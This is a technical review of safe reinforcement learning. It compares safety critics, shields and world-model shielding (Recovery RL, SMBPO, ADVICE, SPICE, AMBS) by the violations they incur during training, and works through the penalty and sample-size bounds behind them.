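A safety critic that needs examples of violations can learn from data recorded in advance. Recovery RL uses a set of recorded transitions that includes violations to train a safety critic and a recovery policy, which is optimized only to lower the critic's risk estimate. A separate task policy then learns the task without accounting for safety. Whenever the critic's risk estimate for the task policy's proposed action is too high, the recovery policy acts instead.

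Thananjeyan and colleagues produced the recorded violations deliberately. For the navigation tasks, they placed the agent in various parts of the environment and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task where a robot arm has to pull out one block without toppling the others, they guided the arm to the block and added random noise to its movements once it was close. They supplied 20,000 transitions for that task, but 1,000 were enough for good performance, and performance fell sharply with fewer.

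Recovery RL performed much worse without pretraining. Its performance dropped much less when the researchers kept the pretraining but stopped updating the critic and the recovery policy afterwards. The recorded data therefore contained most of the information about danger that the agent needed, at least in this task.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also found that giving their critic 1,000 transitions from the car maze, labelled by whether the car was in a trap, significantly reduced failures during training. Both results suggest that about a thousand well-chosen transitions can replace a lot of trial and error. An agent driving at random might spend most of its time nowhere near an obstacle, so these results don't show that a thousand ordinary steps would be enough.

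These transitions also count as real interaction if someone collects them on the real machine. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires violations in the environment, but argue that a person can supervise these violations. That is acceptable when a robot knocks over a few blocks, but not when the violation involves a loaded truck on a public road.

Choosing the recorded data is also tricky. *Learning to be Safe* (2020), which introduced a related method called SQRL, explains that the critic needs varied examples of unsafe situations, but if they all come from reckless behaviour, it overestimates the danger. A reckless driver who speeds up 10 tiles from the ledge never brakes in time, so the critic learns that speeding up there is fatal, although a careful driver could still stop. SQRL therefore trains the critic on data from policies that the critic already restrains.

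Even a good critic may not prevent violations. In most Recovery RL tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy did not find a way out. In the block tasks, a recovery policy that planned with a learned dynamics model did much better than one trained from the critic alone.

### A penalty that needs only short forecasts

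Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), which Thomas and colleagues presented in 2021, learns the dynamics with neural networks and penalizes violations so heavily that the best policy avoids them. It has no safety critic and does not block actions. Unlike methods that use a safety critic, it needs an engineer to specify the unsafe states.

The size of the penalty depends on H, the number of steps within which every irrecoverable state is assumed to lead to a violation. For the robot on the slippery floor, ten steps are enough if its top speed is 10.

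How large does the penalty have to be? Suppose rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives −C at every step. An agent that makes an irrecoverable mistake can at best collect r_max for H steps before the penalties start. Its discounted total is at most

[r_max × (1 − γ^H) − C × γ^H] / (1 − γ)

An agent that stays safe receives at least r_min at every step, for a total of at least r_min / (1 − γ). The safe choice is always better if

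C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

An optimal policy then takes a safe action whenever one exists. The table shows the smallest sufficient penalty for rewards between 0 and 1 and the experiments' discount factor, γ = 0.99.

| Horizon H | γ^H | C must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 151 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 23,000 |

A small penalty is enough for short horizons because the agent also loses all its future rewards, but the penalty grows exponentially with longer horizons because discounting makes a distant punishment count for less. A penalty of 23,000 in a task where no step earns more than 1 would make learning very hard, since wrongly predicting even a tiny chance of a violation would outweigh everything else. When Thomas and colleagues raised the penalty by hand, the agent committed fewer violations but learned its task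 more slowly.

The argument so far assumes perfect knowledge of the dynamics. Thomas and colleagues prove a weaker result for a learned model. The model must predict a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent must plan for the worst state in that set. If some action's worst-case value is at least the value of staying safe while earning the lowest reward, the agent's preferred action is safe. The sets have to be large far from the recorded data, so often no action will meet this condition.

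The working algorithm departs from the theorem by averaging the predictions of several trained networks, because planning for the worst prediction made the agent too cautious to explore. The theory also covers only deterministic environments. An appendix sketches an extension to random ones, where an action counts as irrecoverable if its risk of a violation is at least p and the chance that the violation comes within H steps is at least q. The condition on the penalty can then be met only if q × γ^H is greater than p. But the appendix notes that q cannot exceed p, and γ^H is below 1, so no penalty satisfies the condition. This makes sense, because with p at 5%, an action with a 5.1% risk is penalized hardly more than one with a 4.9% risk, and a small extra reward can make up the difference.

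The paper doesn't report how much random data SMBPO collects at the start. SMBPO then updates the dynamics networks every 250 real steps and recalculates C from the highest and lowest rewards so far. When it trains the policy, 90% of the transitions in each batch are simulated. A horizon of ten steps worked slightly better than five.

In each of the four tasks, a simulated robot had to move forward. A one-legged hopper, a four-legged ant and a humanoid had to avoid falling over, and a two-legged "cheetah" had to keep its head off the ground. SMBPO matched or exceeded the returns of four methods that don't use a dynamics model, with a fraction of their violations. The paper plots the violations as curves but gives no totals. SMBPO without the penalty learned about as quickly but had more violations.

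The comparison was less favourable to safety critics than it looks, because the critics tested, including Recovery RL and SQRL, had short horizons. Thomas and colleagues followed the Recovery RL paper's tuning procedure and tried only 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 as discount factors for the critics. With a factor of 0.6, a violation that is certain to happen five steps ahead gets an estimate of at most 0.13, which is below the thresholds of 0.2 to 0.4 for blocking an action. With the settings they chose, the critics could block an action only if a violation was possible within about four steps, or two for the humanoid. This horizon was shorter than SPICE's, although a critic can in principle predict violations hundreds of steps ahead. Some later methods combine the two approaches by using a critic to extend a world model's forecast.

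### A shield trained on 1,000 unprotected episodes

More recent work still needs violations. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues describe a neural shield called ADVICE in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (2024), presented at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2025. ADVICE requires no dynamics model, definition of unsafe states or cost signal, only episodes that end in success or failure. The agent first learns without protection for 1,000 episodes. In most of the tasks an episode can last 1,000 steps, so this phase can take up to a million real steps.

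ADVICE uses very few of those steps. It labels an action unsafe if the action led directly to a crash, and safe if the action was the first of an episode or led directly to success. It leaves all other actions out of the training data. If episodes end as soon as the agent crashes or reaches the goal, each provides at most two labelled examples, so 1,000 episodes provide at most 2,000.

An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns to represent each state-action pair by two numbers. Training pulls examples with the same label together and pushes the others apart. To judge a new action, the shield finds the five nearest examples and accepts the action if at least four are safe. The required number varies between three and five, depending on how often the agent has crashed recently. If the shield rejects an action, it checks a grid of alternatives and picks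 the acceptable one with the highest expected reward. If none is acceptable, the agent takes its original action.

The labels cover only one step ahead. ADVICE can reject an action earlier if the situation resembles one just before a crash, but it never learns which earlier decision made the crash unavoidable. In the main tasks, the state consists of distance readings (32 numbers in one task) and doesn't include the car's speed, so the shield can't distinguish a car approaching an obstacle slowly from one approaching it fast.

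Bethell and colleagues tested ADVICE on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The car had to reach goals, press buttons or drive in circles without hitting obstacles. They report that it committed about 50% fewer violations with ADVICE than with existing methods and reached a similar number of goals. On a task with randomly placed obstacles, the car crashed between 50 and 58 times in 1,000 episodes, depending on the settings.

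The main charts start at episode 1,000 and reset every method's violation count to zero at that point. This fairly shows how well the finished shield works, but it leaves out the crashes that trained the shield, which matter most to anyone paying for the car. The full curves are in an appendix. Starting the shield after 500 episodes avoids some early crashes but prevents fewer of the later ones.

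A conservative safety critic reduced violations only slightly in the same tests. Bethell and colleagues blame the scarcity of failure signals, which come only at the end of an episode. That fits the argument about delayed violations, but they also paired the critic with a different learning algorithm from the original and gave it a signal of 0.2 per crash instead of 1, so the result is weak evidence against the original method.

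Their transfer experiment is more encouraging. They trained a shield on randomly placed obstacles, then used it from the first episode in a task where the obstacles formed a fixed wall. The shield cut violations by more than half over 1,000 episodes. An operator with many similar robots could therefore go through the unprotected phase only once, perhaps in a simulator, as long as the new environment resembles the old one.

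### Learning from logs with few violations

Much of the latest work trains on existing logs instead of exploring. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes FOCAL, which learns one critic for reward and one for hazards without any interaction with the environment. Each transition trains the policy through only one critic, which removes the need to weigh reward against safety. FOCAL builds on an approach that seeks reward in states where the agent can still stay safe and tries to limit future violations everywhere else.

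A log from a careful operator contains few violations for these methods to learn from. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) describes a method for inferring a hidden constraint without examples of violations. On five simulated robot tasks, its policies had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than those of an earlier method that had more data. On one walking task, another earlier method was safer than the new one but earned far less reward.

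Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* that when a log contains almost no violations, existing methods often treat all the recorded states as equally safe, even those from which a violation is unavoidable and only a few steps away. Their method, PROCO, learns a dynamics model from the log and uses a large language model to turn a written description of the unsafe states into a cost function, so it can estimate risks that never appear in the data. It reduced violations on Safety Gymnasium tasks when combined with various existing methods. PROCO can work without recorded violations, but unlike a safety critic, it needs a dynamics model and a human description of what is unsafe.

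## A shield and a safety critic compared on ten control tasks

Anderson and colleagues argued that safety critics need too much unsafe experience, and they tested SPICE against one. They trained agents on ten simulated control tasks with three methods and counted the safety violations during training. They ran each method with nine random seeds per task and cut off every run after 48 hours.

The tasks come from *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, and all have continuous states and actions:

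- In acc (adaptive cruise control), a car has to follow another closely without hitting it.
- In mountain-car, a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill by rolling back and forth, without going over the crest of the hill on the left.
- In pendulum, the agent has to swing a pendulum upright and keep its angular velocity within a limit.
- In obstacle, obstacle2 and car-racing, a robot has to reach a goal without touching an obstacle. The obstacle lies beside the shortest path in obstacle and across it in obstacle2. In car-racing, the robot has to drive around the obstacle and back.
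- In road, road-2d and the noisy versions of both, a car has to reach its destination without breaking a speed limit.

To test a safety critic, the researchers replaced the shield in SPICE's code with a conservative critic like the one Bharadhwaj and colleagues designed. They kept everything else the same, including the ten unprotected episodes at the start.

The third competitor was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. CPO changes the policy in small steps, each of which should raise the reward while keeping the expected number of violations below a limit. It learns no dynamics model and doesn't check individual actions, so the agent can take a dangerous action as long as the policy doesn't do so too often on average. Anderson and colleagues also tried MPC-RCE, which uses a learned model, but they dropped it because it finished only 162 episodes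 on average in two days.

| Task | SPICE | Safety critic | CPO | Critic ÷ SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mountain-car | 6 | 2,389 | 2,374 | 398 |
| obstacle | 2 | 124 | 708 | 62 |
| pendulum | 1,211 | 2,610 | 1,933 | 2.2 |
| road-2d | 41 | 64 | 103 | 1.6 |
| noisy-road-2d | 31 | 37 | 286 | 1.2 |
| obstacle2 | 1,861 | 1,773 | 5,592 | 0.95 |
| car-racing | 1,169 | 1,047 | 2,047 | 0.90 |
| acc | 286 | 137 | 684 | 0.48 |
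| road | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| noisy-road | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The paper reports that, on average, the critic had 3.77 times as many violations as SPICE, and CPO had 9.48 times as many.

### Two tasks produce most of the average

These averages are geometric means, so 3.77 is the eighth root of the product of the eight ratios in the last column. The two road tasks without any violations are left out because zero divided by zero is undefined.

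A geometric mean is a reasonable way to average ratios. If one method has twice as many violations as another on one task and half as many on a second task, the geometric mean is 1, while the ordinary mean is 1.25. The geometric mean is also more conservative here, since the ordinary mean of the eight ratios is about 58. But it is sensitive to small changes in the count on tasks where SPICE had almost no violations. If SPICE had one violation on obstacle instead of two, the average would have risen from 3.77 to 4.11. A hundred fewer SPICE violations on obstacle2 would have raised it only to 3.79.

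Without mountain-car and obstacle, the critic's average falls to about 1.09, so the two methods were nearly level on the other six tasks. CPO's average falls to about 2.78, and SPICE had fewer violations than CPO on all eight tasks, so the evidence that SPICE is safer than CPO remains strong. Against the critic, SPICE had fewer violations on five tasks and more on three. Some of the gaps are small enough to be chance. One of them, 1,861 against 1,773, is only 5%, and the paper's table doesn't show how much the nine runs differed.

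The comparison changes again when we add up the violations across all ten tasks. SPICE had 4,607, the critic 8,181 and CPO 13,727, so the critic had about 1.8 times as many as SPICE. A sum has its own bias, because it mostly reflects the tasks where violations are common. Mountain-car alone accounts for two thirds of the difference between SPICE and the critic.

The two extreme tasks are still worth keeping. On mountain-car, the shield prevented nearly all the violations that the critic allowed, which matters to anyone with a similar problem. But the average of 3.77 isn't a reliable guide to an eleventh task, where the shield might make an enormous difference or hardly any.

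Anderson and colleagues don't discuss what sets the two tasks apart. For obstacle, a plausible explanation is that the shortest path misses the obstacle, so the robot is in danger only while it is exploring. A critic has to learn about the obstacle from collisions, which happen early, and by the time it has learned enough, the policy may no longer go near the obstacle. An engineer has marked the unsafe states for SPICE, so it has the obstacle's position from the start and needs to learn only how the robot moves.

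When the obstacle lies across the path, SPICE's violations rise from 2 to 1,861. The robot then has to pass close to the obstacle to succeed, so small errors in the model matter much more. This explanation fits mountain-car less well, because the car has to reverse up the hill whose crest it must not cross.

### Why the critic was safer on three tasks

Anderson and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the results on acc, car-racing and obstacle2. First, SPICE replaces its learned model with a linear approximation, which can be quite inaccurate. Second, SPICE has a horizon of five steps, while a critic estimates long-term risk and so may catch an action whose consequences come much later.

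Wang and Zhu collected some evidence on the approximation when they ran SPICE again for their comparison with VELM. They used five seeds and recorded how often each shield changed the agent's action:

| Task | SPICE | VELM |
|---|---|---|
| acc | 78% | 23% |
| obstacle | 70% | 11% |
| car-racing | 44% | 17% |
| obstacle2 | 34% | 26% |
| road-2d | 18% | 3% |
| pendulum | 0% | 7% |

On acc, SPICE overrode the agent's actions almost four times out of five, yet in the original experiment it had about twice as many violations as the critic. Its predictions were probably bad, since a shield whose only flaw was not looking far enough ahead would intervene too rarely.

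On pendulum, by contrast, the shield changed almost no actions in the second experiment, although the agent had more than a thousand violations on this task in the first. If the shield behaved the same way in both experiments, it can hardly be why SPICE had fewer violations on pendulum than the critic. Something else in the training must have caused the difference, or the critic may have increased violations.

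SPICE's result on obstacle also looks a little less impressive. It prevented nearly all collisions, but apparently by correcting most of the robot's actions, and VELM's results show that so many corrections weren't necessary.

Anderson has since worked on a replacement for the local approximations. *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that learns a single linear model of the dynamics. The model can be an ordinary linear regression on the state, or it can first convert the state into a larger set of features in which the dynamics are closer to linear. The paper reports significantly fewer violations than existing safe learning methods in complex control tasks.

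### Shorter and longer horizons

To choose the horizon, Anderson and colleagues ran SPICE on the benchmarks with several values. A horizon of one step gave poor safety on most tasks. The agent often ended up in states with no safe action left, like the robot on the slippery floor. On the obstacle benchmark, violations fell steadily as the horizon grew.

However, very long horizons led to more violations on acc, mountain-car and noisy-road-2d. The accumulated error eventually left the shield with no acceptable sequence of actions, so the simple backup controller took over.

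The shield therefore fails in much the same way when its horizon is too short or too long, because it runs out of acceptable actions. Lengthening the horizon fixes this only when it is too short, while a horizon that is too long needs a more accurate model or a better approximation.

The tests also help to decide between the two explanations for acc, the five-step horizon and the approximation. If the horizon were the main problem, looking further ahead should have helped, but very long horizons made things worse. This result and the high rate of interventions both point to the approximation. They don't settle the matter, because a moderately longer horizon might still have helped.

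A horizon of five steps gave good safety on most tasks without getting in the way of learning, and the researchers used it throughout. They note that choosing the horizon separately for each task could give better results. But they chose it using the same tasks they then used to compare SPICE with its competitors, and they report no similar search for the critic's settings. This may matter most on mountain-car, where the result depends on the horizon and strongly affects the average. If another horizon had raised SPICE's violations there from 6 to 60, the critic's average would have been 2.8 times SPICE's instead of 3.77.

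Searching for a horizon would be a problem in a real application because each one tried requires a separate training run, with its own unprotected start and violations. An operator with one expensive robot can't choose the horizon this way without a simulator.

### What a count of violations leaves out

The experiment shows convincingly that SPICE causes less harm than CPO during training, but it doesn't measure how many real steps each method needs before violations become rare. A method with a hundred violations in its first thousand steps and none afterwards would have the same number in the table as one with a hundred spread evenly over the whole run. The paper's charts show how violations build up over time, but Anderson and colleagues don't report when each method reaches a set target, such as "at most one violation in 100 episodes".

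They come closest with a small test on a robot that has to reach a goal without entering a forbidden area. Every 100 episodes, they sampled 100 trajectories from each method and plotted each method's worst one. After 300 episodes, SPICE's worst trajectory was still safe, while those of the critic and CPO were unsafe.

A hundred safe trajectories in a row imply, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a violation is below about 3% per episode. If the episodes had the 200-step cap that the earlier paper used for such tasks, the robot had taken at most 60,000 real steps before this test, and the test would have taken up to 20,000 more. The result is useful, but the paper runs the test on only one task.

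The 48-hour computing limit also complicates the comparison, because the methods run at different speeds and can complete different amounts of interaction in that time. SPICE solves at least one quadratic program at every real step, while CPO solves none. If a slow method reaches the limit earlier in its training, it has had fewer steps in which violations could occur. The paper doesn't report which runs, if any, reached the limit, so it is hard to tell whether this affected the results.

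Anderson and colleagues wrote their own version of the critic because the code of Bharadhwaj and colleagues wasn't available. Their critic program differed from their shield program only in how it filtered actions, so a difference in violations can't come from a better learning algorithm or a better dynamics model. The drawback is that the people who invented the shield also built the critic they compared it with.

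They describe training the critic conservatively and resampling actions until one passes, but they don't mention the penalty that the original method adds to the policy's training, which teaches the policy to stop proposing dangerous actions. A version without that penalty would probably have more violations, since the filter would have to keep catching the same mistakes.

The two methods also receive different information: SPICE gets a description of the unsafe states, while the critic gets only a signal after each failure. Using such a description makes sense when one is available, and the experiment shows what the shield can do with it. The comparison is irrelevant for a robot that sees only camera images.

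On most tasks SPICE earned slightly less reward than CPO and about as much as the critic. Anderson and colleagues consider this loss of reward acceptable. Wang and Zhu compared SPICE with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that ignores safety, and found that the shield substantially reduced the reward, which they attribute to its frequent interventions.

### More recent comparisons

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 compare shields with other ways of learning safely, though the shield often starts with more knowledge. One example is *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, which tests a Gaussian-process shield on ten tasks, including versions of mountain-car, obstacle and road. At the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in every test on all ten tasks, while CPO achieved this on only two.

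But this shield needs a backup policy and a set of states in which that policy is known to be safe indefinitely, and CPO gets neither. The paper says the comparison isn't directly fair. On the hardest task, a one-legged hopping robot, the shield replaced every action with the backup policy's. The robot never fell and earned exactly 1,000 points, the full bonus for staying upright. CPO earned 1,005 points and was unsafe 2.4% of the time.

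*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a shield that allowed no violations during training in ten runs. The same learning algorithm without a shield had violations in 4.6% of episodes, and two competing methods, RAC and LNT, also had some. The shielded agent's final reward was about 12% lower than the unshielded agent's. Early in training, the shield often aborted the agent's attempts.

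In the clearest of these comparisons, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (November 2026), Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues ran each method with ten seeds and chose settings so that all methods used similar numbers of environment steps per policy update. The agent drives through a simulated grid town. In about half of the episodes, it is school time and pedestrians stand on the shortest route to the goal. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, breaks a safety rule or runs out of steps.

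The shield in this experiment is a set of logical rules that checks one step ahead. It uses sensor readings for the four neighbouring cells and rates an action as unsafe if it would take the agent into a cell with a pedestrian. The policy then becomes less likely to choose actions rated unsafe.

Its competitor is a safety critic that rates whole manoeuvres, called options, such as "drive up to the next intersection". The critic learns the probability that every step of the manoeuvre will be safe. After each step, training moves its estimate towards this target:

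safety of this step × (1 if the manoeuvre is over, otherwise the critic's estimate for the rest of it)

If the rules rate the three steps of a manoeuvre as 1, 1 and 0, the critic learns to rate the whole manoeuvre as 0, even though its first two steps are harmless. The policy can then avoid it at the intersection, where other manoeuvres are still possible.

On one of the two maps, the agent has a 30% chance at each step of repeating its last action instead of taking the one it has just chosen. Suppose it drives up to a cell next to a pedestrian. The rules allow this because that cell is empty. At the next step they forbid driving on, so the agent chooses to stop, but 30% of the time it drives on anyway and hits the pedestrian. This is a simple case of the ledge problem, and a one-step shield can't solve it however accurate its rules are.

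On this map, all the methods learned to reach the goal by a nearly optimal route. The agent with the critic had 75% fewer violations than the agent with the one-step shield, even though the critic learned from scratch alongside the policy. It also had 80% fewer than an agent that chose among the same manoeuvres but had only an adjustable penalty for violations. The second comparison matters because driving from one intersection to the next might be safer in itself than choosing every step.

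The other map was larger and had no inertia. The critic reduced violations by 87% compared with an agent that used the same manoeuvres without protection. The agent with the one-step shield had few violations, but it never learned to reach the goal, so Ascari and colleagues don't count this as a success.

The shield that lost to the critic here had no dynamics model and checked only one step ahead, a horizon that also worked badly for SPICE, so this result does not necessarily contradict the SPICE experiment. It is stronger evidence for the value of a longer horizon than for any general difference between neural networks and shields. A shield with a learned model and a five-step horizon might have detected the danger from inertia in time, but none of the methods tested was of that kind.

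The critic also had help that the one in the SPICE experiment lacked. It learned from the same safety rules that the one-step shield used. The researchers supplied the four manoeuvres and assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors free of noise. When they trained the critic in advance, it had 98% fewer violations than the one-step shield on the map with inertia, but this required a separate phase of data collection.

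## Shielding with a world model: how accurate a long forecast must be

A one-step shield misses many dangers, but very long horizons made SPICE less safe on several tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried to look 30 steps ahead in video games where the agent sees only the screen. Their method, AMBS, replaces SPICE's linear approximation with a world model, a neural network that compresses what the agent has seen into an internal state and predicts how that state will change after each action.

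The agent learns the world model from real interaction, starting with a number of random episodes without any safety check. The shield then filters its actions, and the model keeps learning from the results. With each real step, the agent also receives labels such as "hit" or "out of oxygen", from which it learns to predict violations. As with SPICE, someone has to define what counts as unsafe, but here they don't have to write the definition as a set of inequalities.

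### Counting violations in 512 simulated futures

Like Recovery RL, AMBS has a task policy that ignores safety and a backup policy that ignores reward, but it trains both on simulated rollouts. When the task policy proposes an action, the world model simulates 512 possible futures, each starting with that action and then following the task policy. The futures differ because the model's predictions and the policy's choices both involve chance. If enough of them contain no violation, the agent takes the proposed action; otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action.

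Goodall and Belardinelli wanted the agent to have at least a 90% chance of avoiding violations for 30 steps, and they allowed for an error of 9 percentage points in the estimate. At least 99% of the 512 simulated futures therefore had to be safe, so the shield rejected an action if more than 5 contained a violation.

Sampling error hardly matters here. If the risk of a violation under the world model were 5.5%, about 28 of the 512 simulated futures would contain one on average, and the chance of seeing 5 or fewer would be less than one in a million. Simulating more futures wouldn't correct errors in the model itself, however. At 15 steps per future, each decision takes 7,680 simulated steps, or about 77 billion over 10 million decisions, and none of these count as real interaction.

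SPICE approves an action if at least one safe sequence can follow it. AMBS checks what the current task policy would do next, so it is stricter when that policy is unsafe. Suppose the robot on the slippery floor is 20 tiles from the ledge at speed 3, and its policy always speeds up. It would go over the edge in four steps, so AMBS hands control to the backup policy. SPICE's rule would let the robot speed up once, because it would then have 16 tiles left and need only 6 to stop. As the task policy learns to brake, AMBS lets it drive closer to the ledge. But the backup policy also has to learn to brake, and it may not be able to when the shield is first used.

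### How 15 simulated steps cover a 30-step horizon

The simulations stop after 15 steps, or about one second of play. Goodall and Belardinelli wanted two seconds, but the model's errors compound, as they explained in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), an earlier version of the work.

AMBS uses safety critics to estimate the costs that come after the simulated steps. It gives a violation a cost of 10, multiplied by 0.997 for each step of delay, so a violation costs 10 at the first step, 9.17 at step 30 and 9.14 at step 31. If the predictions are right, a future with a total cost of at least 9.17 contains a violation within 30 steps. AMBS therefore adds a critic's estimate to the predicted costs of the simulated steps and compares the total with 9.17. The critics ignore everything after the first violation, because otherwise two distant violations could add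 up to the cost of a near one.

This works when a violation is almost certain, as it is for the robot at 4 tiles and speed 4. It works less well when a state is only risky, because a critic estimates an average over possible continuations. If half of them end in a violation, the estimate is at most 5, and the shield classifies the future as safe. In principle, the shield could approve an action even if all 512 futures stopped in states with a 50% risk.

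The critics learn from rollouts in the same world model and inherit its mistakes, so Goodall and Belardinelli's claim that they extend the horizon without accumulating errors is only partly true. AMBS trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, which avoids needless interventions but makes missed dangers more likely. The conservative critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues instead overestimates the danger of unfamiliar actions.

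### Small errors add up

Goodall and Belardinelli measure model error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the wind blows a drone off course 12% of the time and the model predicts 10%, the distance is 0.02.

Let α be the largest such distance for a single step in any state. Now imagine running the model and the real environment side by side from the same state, with their random outcomes matched as closely as possible. They move to the same next state except with probability α. If they are still together, the same is true of the next step, and so on. After n steps, the probability that they have separated is at most nα. The model's estimate of the risk can therefore be wrong by at most nα, and to keep this error below ε it is enough that

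α ≤ ε/n

To keep the error in the estimated risk within 0.1, the model can be off by up to 0.02 per step over 5 steps, but by only 0.0033 per step over 30. A model that is off by 0.01 per step could misjudge the risk over 30 steps by as much as 30 percentage points, more than three times what the AMBS threshold allows for.

The theorem in the AMBS paper makes the slightly stronger claim that if α ≤ ε/n, the total error stays below ε even when it includes the sampling error of the simulated futures. The proof wrongly limits model error to half of ε. Suppose ε is 10% and the model predicts no violations, but each step actually has a 1 in 300 chance of one. The true risk over 30 steps is then 9.5%, while the proof would limit it to 5%. The designers can fix this by halving α or by simulating enough futures to make the sampling error negligible, which takes only computing time.

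### From 7,000 visits to 254,000

How much real interaction does it take to make α this small? In a small environment the agent can estimate transition probabilities by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the following number of visits to each pair of state and action is enough:

|S|² × n²/ε² × ln(2|A||S|/δ)

Here |A| is the number of actions, |S| is the number of states, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. According to the paper, |S| can be replaced by 4 in a grid world, since only four next states are possible. The third column of the table shows the result for 4 next states, 4 actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

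| Horizon n | Largest error per step | Visits, AMBS bound | Visits, sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10,300 | 280 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 258,000 | 7,000 |
| 15 | 0.0067 | 2.3 million | 63,000 |
| 30 | 0.0033 | 9.3 million | 254,000 |

The last column uses a standard argument that wastes less. Total variation distance concerns events, and with four possible next states there are only 14 events to check: every group of next states except the empty one and the one that contains all four. For each group, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, limits the chance that m visits underestimate its probability by more than α to e^(−2mα²). An overestimate needs no separate check, because it means that the remaining next states have been underestimated. The chance that any of the 14 estimates is too low is at most 14e^(−2mα²), and setting this equal to δ gives

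m = ln(14/δ) / (2α²)

The AMBS bound is about 37 times larger, mainly because it requires each of the four probabilities to be accurate to within α/4.

Both columns grow with the square of the horizon. A forecast twice as long needs a model twice as accurate per step, and halving the error of an estimated probability takes four times as many samples. Going from 5 steps to 30 therefore multiplies the data by 36. In the corresponding calculation for SPICE's tolerated failure rate, the factor was 6. There the model had to pass a test without a single failure, which takes far fewer samples than measuring a probability precisely.

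For a grid with 100 cells and 4 actions, visiting each of the 400 cell-action pairs 254,000 times takes about 100 million real steps, even if the agent visits them all equally often. Requiring all 400 estimates to be accurate at once roughly doubles this.

These numbers of visits are sufficient, but far fewer may be enough. An action needs the most visits when its outcomes are about equally likely. If an action has had the same outcome in all of its first 900 visits, the agent can already be 95% confident that any other outcome has a probability below 1 in 300, which is accurate enough for a 30-step forecast. Goodall and Belardinelli also suggest that only the states relevant to safety may need accurate predictions. Errors also don't always add up, because an overestimate at one step can cancel an underestimate at another.

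*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a newer bound that grows in proportion to |S| instead of |S|², but still grows with the square of the horizon.

### The guarantee does not reach the screen images

An agent that plays from screen images can't count visits, because it hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, therefore restate the condition with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far one distribution is from another. It must be at most

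ε² / (2n²)

This implies a total variation distance of at most ε/(2n). That is half the limit in the first AMBS paper, so it also leaves enough room for the sampling error.

The restatement is useful because world models are already trained to reduce a divergence of this kind. DreamerV3, the world model in AMBS, predicts its next internal state at each step, then computes that state from the new image. Training brings its predictions closer to the computed states. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the error in predicting the real state can't exceed the error in predicting the internal state. Their proof assumes that the internal state retains everything the agent's past observations reveal about the real state.

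The model must be very accurate, though. For ε = 0.1, the divergence must be at most 0.0002 at a horizon of 5 steps and 0.0000056 at 30. DreamerV3 stops reducing the divergence once it falls below 1, to keep the model from making its internal state easy to predict by leaving out information. The model may still predict violations well, since much of the remaining error may concern image details that don't affect safety. But the theorem no longer guarantees this, so the evidence for AMBS with images has to come from experiments.

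### Five Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five Atari games with safety rules that other researchers had written. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent must not crash. In Assault, it must not be hit or let its weapon overheat. In Seaquest, it steers a submarine that must not be hit, run out of oxygen or surface without a rescued diver. Each agent trained for 10 million real steps, and the table compares DreamerV3 with and without the shield.

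| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, AMBS | Reduction | Best score, no shield | Best score, AMBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% | 24 | 24 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% | 4,860 | 145,550 |
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% | 2,369 | 2,367 |

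AMBS reduced violations in every game and never noticeably lowered the best score. A version of DreamerV3 with an adjustable penalty for violations did worse than AMBS in all five games, and in KungFuMaster and Enduro it had more violations than DreamerV3 with no protection. Goodall and Belardinelli think AMBS scored well because violations are usually bad play in these games.

Even so, 10,936 violations would be far too many for a real robot. The total is high partly because the threshold permits violations in 10% of 30-step stretches. Ten million steps contain about 333,000 such stretches, so one violation in each permitted stretch would add up to about 33,000. In DoubleDunk, Seaquest and Enduro, the agent exceeded that number. The comparison is rough because one accident can last several steps and the totals include early training, when the world model was still poorly trained. Goodall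 and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees at that stage, since the agent has to learn every component from scratch, and they suggest starting from recorded or expert data. They don't report how many steps it took before violations became rare.

The shielded agent's weakest result was in Enduro, where it had more violations than two standard agents with no world model and no protection, IQN (129,012) and Rainbow (108,000). Goodall and Belardinelli have no clear explanation but suspect that DreamerV3 may suit this game less well.

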